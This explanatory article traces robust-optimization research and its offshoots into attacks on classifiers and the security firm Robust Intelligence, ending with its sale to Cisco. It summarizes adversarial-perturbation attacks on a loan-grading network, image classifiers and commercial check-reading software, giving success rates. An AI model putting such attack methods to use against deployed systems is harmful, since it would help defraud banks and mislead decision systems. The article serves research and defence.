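The second test was influence maximization on a network of 7,115 Wikipedia users and 103,689 votes between them. Chen and colleagues made ten random versions of the network, each keeping about 1% of the links, and looked for ten people who would reach many others in all ten versions. After 200 rounds, their method's worst-case reach was 94 people. A greedy algorithm run on the average of the ten versions reached 82, and a mix of the greedy solutions for each version reached 57. With three people and 1.5% of the links, the figures were 66, 47 and 36.

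The random mix was hardly necessary on this network. The best single set from the 200 rounds achieved 99.5% of the mix's worst-case value in the first experiment and 85.5% in the second. In an artificial network where everyone is linked to everyone else, the best single set achieved as little as 51%.

### What was new

The game argument had precedents. In *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014), Ben-Tal, Hazan, Koren and Mannor used an oracle in much the same way for convex problems, and suggested that the convexity requirement might be relaxed in some cases. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler set up the same game with each training example as a separate condition. They also averaged the resulting models' predictions when the loss is convex in the prediction.

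In the published NIPS reviews of *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, one reviewer asked for a clear statement of what the paper added to Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's work. The proceedings version explains that their theorem requires a learner with a small mistake bound, meaning its total loss stays below a fixed number no matter how many examples it sees. This is realistic only if some model fits all the examples almost perfectly. The 2017 theorem applies when every model does badly under some condition and when the oracle is only approximate.

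Another reviewer called the main theorem "a standard argument" but judged the contribution solid and widely applicable. The reviewer also found the title misleading, because the hard part of a non-convex problem is building the oracle, and the paper assumes that one exists. Only the submodular application had a full guarantee. Chen and colleagues kept the title but replaced the term "Bayesian oracle", which a reviewer had questioned, with "stochastic oracle".

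### Conditions outside the list

The guarantee covers only the m listed conditions and weighted mixes of them, so a network trained for a checkerboard background has no guarantee for a striped one.

Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to infinitely many conditions, described by a parameter w that can take any value in a convex set. The loss must be concave in w and must not change faster than w does. The adversary then adjusts w by gradient steps, and the added term becomes √(2/T) times the largest possible length of w. Mixes of a finite list of conditions satisfy these assumptions, but many natural families do not. For example, a network's loss is unlikely to be concave in the angle by which an image is rotated.

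Singer returned to the problem with two other co-authors, Kalimeris and Kaplun, in *Robust Influence Maximization for Hyperparametric Models* (2019). Here the conditions are all possible values of d numbers that, together with people's characteristics, determine how likely one person is to convince another. The expected reach changes only gradually with these numbers, so a large enough random sample of values can stand in for all of them, and multiplicative weights can handle the sample. The sample size in the theorem is polynomial in the size of the network if d is fixed, but for 1,000 people, 10,000 links, d = 2 and an allowed error of one person, it is on the order of 10^15 values, ignoring constants and logarithms.

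Adversarial perturbations are a different problem, because the adversary in the 2017 game chooses weights for whole conditions, each of which applies to all images alike, whereas an attacker can choose a change for each image separately. Suppose one corruption fools a network on half of all images and another fools it on the other half. The worst-case error over the two conditions is 50%, but an attacker who picks the right corruption for each image causes 100% error. The algorithm also couldn't list every possible change. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can become slightly lighter or darker, there are about 10^236 changes to a single image, and the algorithm would have to keep a weight for each. The noise in the Pixel set is random, so the results for it are not evidence of resistance to deliberately designed noise.

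A solution that works for every listed condition may fail for similar conditions that were not listed. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) builds directly on the 2017 theorem to advise rejected applicants on what to change in order to be accepted, when several equally accurate models may disagree about a case. Each model is a condition, and the solution is one change that all of them should accept. In a test on US census data with 24 linear models and a limited budget for changes, the algorithm found a change that all 24 accepted for 74% of applicants. For 65% of applicants, 50 similar models that were not on the list also accepted the change. A competing method looked for the smallest change that 12 listed neural networks would all accept. It often did as well as the algorithm on those 12, but 50 other networks all accepted its change in at most 2% of cases.

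### Ordinary training as an oracle

The oracle has to be good for any weights the adversary chooses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neural network training has no such guarantee, and they assume one. The assumption matters because α multiplies τ. If τ is 0.4 and training only comes within a factor of 2.5 of the best possible loss, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

Jabbari measures the oracle's error as a difference instead of a ratio and shows that only the average error over the rounds matters. For decision trees, an exact solver gives a lower bound on the best possible loss in each round, so the error can be checked. For neural networks, Jabbari uses a local search, which gives no such bound, and relies on experiments. Even where the error can be checked, the guarantee may be much too pessimistic. With 12 trees and 100 rounds, the algorithm found a change that all the trees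 accepted in 88.5% of cases, although it had not certified its target accuracy in any of them.

Proving that the training itself succeeds is much harder. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves this for a single neuron and leaves other non-convex problems to future work.

### One model instead of many

Fifty rounds require training and storing 50 networks, then running all of them on each new image. Most current work on worst-case training avoids this by using group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, which has the same objective as the 2017 paper but usually treats groups within the data as the conditions. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, the groups are patients who have had different combinations of medical tests.

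*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case training to language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. The method groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and a version of multiplicative weights gives more influence to groups with high loss. The weights change while a single model is training, so the method doesn't need a fully trained model in each round. For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% in relative terms. These figures measure accuracy across benchmarks, not on the worst group. The method uses the game from later work on Group DRO instead of the 2017 reduction, so it produces one usable model but lacks the guarantee that an oracle would provide.

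Theorists have studied whether the random mix can be avoided when the loss is the error rate, for which averaging predictions offers no guarantee. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example with k inputs and k classifiers, each wrong about a different input. If each condition always presents one particular input, a classifier picked at random has an expected error of 1/k under every condition, but each classifier on its own is always wrong under some condition. A majority vote would solve this example, but Larsen and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always produce a single classifier with the desired guarantee, even when ordinary training is easy. This obstacle disappears if the same input has the same chance of each label under all conditions. Image corruptions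 come close to meeting this requirement, since shrinking an image of a 7, for example, doesn't change its label.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) removes the need to list the groups. The groups may overlap, there may be infinitely many of them, and the predictor must do nearly as well on each group as the best model for that group. Comparing the predictor with each group's best model also keeps one hopelessly noisy condition from dominating the training, as it can under the worst-case loss. The oracle must search for a group and a model together, which is more than ordinary training does. The output is again an average of many predictors, though Okoroafor can turn it into a fixed rule if a computer can put the inputs in order.

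### How much data the worst case requires

The 2017 theorem assumes the loss functions are known, so it doesn't cover how many examples are needed to estimate them. Research on multi-distribution learning has since filled this gap. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) trace the field to separate work by Blum and colleagues, also from 2017, and to later algorithms that play learning strategies against each other.

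Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a class of classifiers is, and let k be the number of distributions. Coming within ε of the best worst-case error takes about (d + k)/ε² examples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning each distribution separately would take about dk/ε². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, learning them jointly takes about a tenth as many examples.

The saving from learning several distributions jointly can vanish when the problem is easier. If the same classifier is best for every distribution and labels are wrong at a limited rate, a single distribution needs only about d/ε examples. Hanashiro and colleagues proved that k distributions require a further k/ε² or dk/ε, whichever is smaller, because the learner has to check its result on each one. When d is below about 1/ε, joint learning needs no fewer examples than learning each distribution separately.

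## From loan and check-reading tests to a security company, 2018 to 2026

A loan applicant may get a lower interest rate by reporting a slightly different income, whereas nobody profits from putting a checkerboard behind a handwritten digit. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2017 algorithm to this kind of misreporting by loan applicants. Its co-authors included Singer and Kojin Oshiba, then a Harvard undergraduate.

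### Loan grades

LendingClub, an online lending platform, gave each loan application a grade from A to G. Interest rates were 5% to 8% for grade A and 25% to 29% for grade G, and moving to a neighbouring grade could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. Sarkar and colleagues had 421,095 applications from 2015 but no access to LendingClub's own model, so they trained a small neural network as a stand-in. It used 44 numerical features, such as credit score and loan-to-income ratio, and 6 others, such as the applicant's state. It predicted the correct grade for 94.46% of test applications.

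They then altered the numerical features with adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Changes averaging 1.3% per feature caused the network to misclassify 95% of applications. Some of the methods required knowledge of the network's internal workings, which an applicant would not have. Sarkar and colleagues also devised a simpler method to represent a person who can adjust only one or two figures. It was less efficient, but changing the loan-to-income ratio alone often changed the grade, and an applicant could change that ratio by rounding.

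The 95% figure overstates what applicants could gain. It counts every wrong grade, including worse ones, such as the paper's example, which goes from A to B. The altered features also include the credit score, which applicants can't simply report differently. Sarkar and colleagues left to future work the question of which features people can change.

For the defence, they ran the 2017 algorithm with six conditions: the unaltered applications and five kinds of perturbation. Three of the five tailor their changes to each application, unlike the background patterns in the digit tests. The other two are simpler and change the same one or two features by a fixed percentage for every applicant. After ten rounds, accuracy under the worst condition was 70%, compared with 50% for training on an equal mix of the six. The worst-case loss fell from 1.0 to 0.6. Since the baseline also trained on perturbed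 data, the improvement comes from changing the weights on the six conditions.

An accuracy of 70% still means that three in ten grades are wrong, compared with about one in eighteen on clean data. The 2017 theorem gives only a weak guarantee here, because with six conditions and ten rounds its added term is about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also doesn't cover new kinds of perturbation, or an attacker who picks the most damaging of the five for each application. Since Sarkar and colleagues never tested LendingClub's own model, their results don't show how easily applicants could have misled it.

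### Attacking several classifiers at once

Another possible defence is to keep several classifiers and choose one at random for each input, so an attacker can't know which one to fool. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, studied how much protection this gives. They reversed the roles of the 2017 game, so that the attacker needs a solution that works against every classifier on a list.

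Take one input whose right answer is known. The learner chooses a classifier c from a set C, with probabilities p. The attacker chooses a perturbation v of limited size, with probabilities q. M(p, q) is the resulting chance of a wrong answer. At the equilibrium p*, q*,

min over c in C of M(c, q*) = max over v of M(p*, v) = λ.

The attacker's mix of perturbations produces an error rate of at least λ whichever classifier the learner uses, and the learner's mix of classifiers keeps the error rate to at most λ whatever the perturbation. Suppose there are two classifiers and two possible perturbations, each of which fools a different classifier. A learner who always uses the same classifier is wrong every time once the attacker knows which one. If both sides choose by tossing a coin, the learner is wrong half the time and neither side can do better, so λ is 1/2. But if a single permitted perturbation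 fools both classifiers, λ is 1 and randomizing doesn't help.

Multiplicative weights can find this equilibrium if an oracle supplies the most damaging perturbation for any mix of classifiers. Perdomo and Singer tried to build this oracle, rather than assume it as the 2017 paper had done with its own. For a fixed number of linear classifiers, they can compute the perturbation exactly in polynomial time. They proved that when the number of classifiers can grow, finding a permitted perturbation with a given error rate is NP-complete, even if every classifier is linear and binary.

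This hardness gives the learner little protection, because it arises only when no permitted perturbation fools all the linear classifiers. In the experiments, some perturbation often fooled them all. When one does, an efficient method comes arbitrarily close to the best attack, as measured by a convex substitute for the error rate.

Perdomo and Singer tested five publicly available image-recognition networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The changes were too small to see. For each photograph, they recorded the average accuracy of the five networks and the accuracy of whichever did best:

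| Attack designed against | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.2% | 99% |
| The average of the five networks' outputs | 26.2% | 55% |
| An equal mix of the five, in a single round | 16.2% | 36% |
| The whole set, by multiplicative weights | 15.1% | 24.2% |

Randomizing therefore helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one network. Against the strongest attack, even a learner who knew the best network for each photograph would be right only 24.2% of the time, so no random choice among the five could do better. This attack requires full knowledge of all five networks, which Perdomo and Singer consider realistic because many practitioners use networks that anyone can download.

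A better attack might lower the figure further, since the oracle for neural networks is only approximate. Perdomo and Singer could also run the exact oracle on handwritten digits, where they used linear classifiers. The best classifier there was 52% accurate against the approximate oracle and 16.8% accurate against the exact one.

### Reading checks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Balkanski, Chase and colleagues tested commercial products instead of stand-ins. All six co-authors, including Singer and Oshiba, listed Robust Intelligence as an affiliation.

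Software that reads text usually converts an image to pure black and white first. An attacker can shift every pixel in a grey or coloured image by an invisible amount, but can only flip pixels between black and white in a converted one, which might make the software hard to fool. Balkanski and colleagues attacked such software with access only to its answers and confidence scores.

They began with models that read single characters. They fooled one digit classifier, which had 99% accuracy, on 80% of the images by changing at most 7 of 784 pixels. They also attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading printed text, using 100 four-letter words that it had read correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the program then read a different English word. For about half the words, changing one pixel was enough.

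For the check test, they licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. The software reads the amount in figures and the amount in words separately, and flags the check if they disagree. An attack succeeds only if both readings change to the same wrong amount. Attacks succeeded on 19 of 111 checks, or 17.1%. In one case the software read a check for $401 as $701. In about three quarters of the successful attacks, it was at least 50% confident in both wrong readings. Those checks differed from the originals by an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide.

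Reading the amount twice helps, since the same kind of attack succeeded nearly every time on the single-character neural networks. The high-confidence attacks also took an average of more than 10,000 trial readings per check, with the attacker able to see the confidence scores. A company that licenses the software can do this, but an ordinary depositor can't. Balkanski and colleagues tested the software, not a bank's whole deposit process, so 17.1% is not an estimate of how often fraud would succeed.

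The same paper proves that very robust classifiers of black-and-white images exist. For images with d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains an image that keeps its label no matter which d/4 − √(2d log m)/2 pixels are changed. With 784 pixels and ten classes, that is about 166 pixels. The proof assigns each class a random pattern of black and white and labels an image by the pattern it most resembles. Two random patterns differ in about half their pixels, so about a quarter of the pixels must change before one pattern becomes closer to another.

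Such a classifier can't read digits, and the guarantee covers only one image per class. For a random image and two classes, a second theorem guarantees an average of √d/8 changes, or 3.5 pixels out of 784. The theorems show that no attack is guaranteed to fool every classifier with few changes, but they don't show that an accurate check reader can also be robust.

### The company's first product

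Robust Intelligence began in 2019. Its *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* lists Singer and Oshiba as founders. Employbl, a jobs directory, also lists Alexander Rilee and Eric Balkanski, who both worked on the check study. Balkanski was also Singer's co-author on optimization from samples.

The first product was the AI Firewall, software that checks the data going into a customer's model. The travel company Expedia became the first customer in September 2020, when the firewall was still a mock-up, according to *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, Warner's account of the company for its first investor, Sequoia Capital. Expedia used models to predict whether someone would book a room or a flight, and its head of data science valued the product for quality control perhaps even more than for security. By December 2021, investors had put in $44 million over three rounds, according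 to Shulman (2021) in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*.

Singer explained the firewall in *Eliminate AI failures*, an interview on the podcast Practical AI recorded around the end of 2021. The company first stress-tested the customer's model, for example by shifting the data or feeding in categories the model had never seen. The firewall then used the results to check new inputs. If someone entered a birth year such as 1985 where the model expected an age, the firewall could detect that the value was impossible and either raise an alert or substitute a typical age.

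A simple range check would also catch that mistake. In another interview, Databricks' *3 T's to Securing AI Systems*, Singer argued that ordinary checks don't take the model into account, so they can't separate errors that would change its output from harmless ones. A system trained on both the model and the data, he argued, should therefore raise fewer false alarms. These claims come from the product's seller and are not measured results.

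### Singer's case for the firewall

Singer gave Sequoia Capital much the same route-planning example that *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* used in 2015. He said the algorithm takes a prediction of travel times, which is never exact, and "treats that as the truth".

Singer said on Practical AI that he had studied whether algorithms can make good decisions with imperfect models, and that "the answer is mathematically no". This overstates the theorems, which show that every algorithm fails on some functions in certain classes. Singer and his co-authors also proved useful guarantees for functions with low curvature, for independent random errors, and for choices among sampled candidates.

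In the same interview, Singer gave examples of other kinds of failure. Twitter users taught a Microsoft chatbot to produce racist language, and the property company Zillow relied on house-price models trained before the pandemic. The Zillow case is closer to the 2017 paper because conditions changed after training. Singer said his company treated all these failures as one category of risk, whatever their cause, but used different algorithms against attackers and against changing conditions.

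He also said the company did not simply train better models because retraining an image classifier to resist adversarial inputs would reduce its accuracy from 98% to 37%. He said no customer would accept that to handle a tiny share of bad inputs. He called the drop "a mathematical fact", but it is an experimental figure for one kind of task, and he was recalling it from two or three years earlier. The loan study suggests a smaller drop. Unaltered applications were one of its six conditions, so accuracy on them was probably not much below 70%, if at all.

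Singer proposed "decoupling", in which one team builds the model and separate software protects it. He pointed out that software engineers don't write a new antivirus program for every application.

### The sale to Cisco

In 2023 the company turned from predictive models to testing and protecting language models. Cisco, a network equipment maker that had already invested in the company, announced in August 2024 that it would buy it. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) gives the completion date as September 24. SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* noted that Cisco had not disclosed the price, but Sequoia Capital later put it at $400 million. Calcalist estimated that the company was worth over $200 million at its last funding round.

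Cisco launched a successor product, AI Defense, on January 15, 2025 (Cisco, 2025). A Cisco executive called the acquired technology its "core secret sauce", according to CRN's *Cisco Amplifies AI Security With AI Defense*. By November 2026, AI Defense was testing AI agents and other applications for weaknesses and blocking unwanted behaviour while they ran. Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Anthropic's model would help plan the product's test attacks.

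Staff from Robust Intelligence also formed Foundation AI, a Cisco research team that develops AI models for security work. The team was still active on December 2, 2026, when *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) released 1,294 tasks for measuring what security agents can do.

Constellation Research's undated profile *Yaron Singer* describes him as a vice president at Cisco working on AI and security. Other people signed the two posts from late 2026, which don't show whether Singer still held that position.

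### What connects the theory to the product

Robust Intelligence said its firewall came from its founders' "research on robust machine learning". NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast* also traces the company to Singer's work at Harvard. The clearest link is that Singer and Oshiba worked on the loan study, which used the 2017 algorithm directly, and then founded the company. A year later they were attacking commercial check readers with Balkanski and Rilee.

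The attack research also resembles what the company sold. Singer told Databricks that writing tests for a model means developing algorithms that fool it, as the check study did. This experience may well have shaped the stress tests, although the check study does not describe its attack as part of a product.

There is no such evidence for the optimization algorithms. The company, Singer and Cisco do not appear to have stated publicly that any product uses the 2017 algorithm or the methods for optimization from samples. Singer's explanation of decoupling suggests that the firewall did not use the 2017 algorithm, because that algorithm makes models robust by retraining them and the firewall was meant to make such retraining unnecessary.

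The sampling theorems describe a failure that this kind of firewall could not fix, because the failure occurs even when all the data are correct. If an optimizer picked an unusual set of billboards, a firewall might flag the set as unfamiliar, but it couldn't find a better one.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Singer founded BIDWAVE, a start-up that calculated what to pay people for posting advertisements on social media. According to Sequoia Capital, BIDWAVE kept producing wrong answers, which he blamed on algorithms that rely on the output of AI models. He told Databricks that later, at Google, he saw small changes in data upset carefully optimized decisions. By his account, these practical failures led him to the theory, which convinced him that better optimization algorithms alone would not prevent them.
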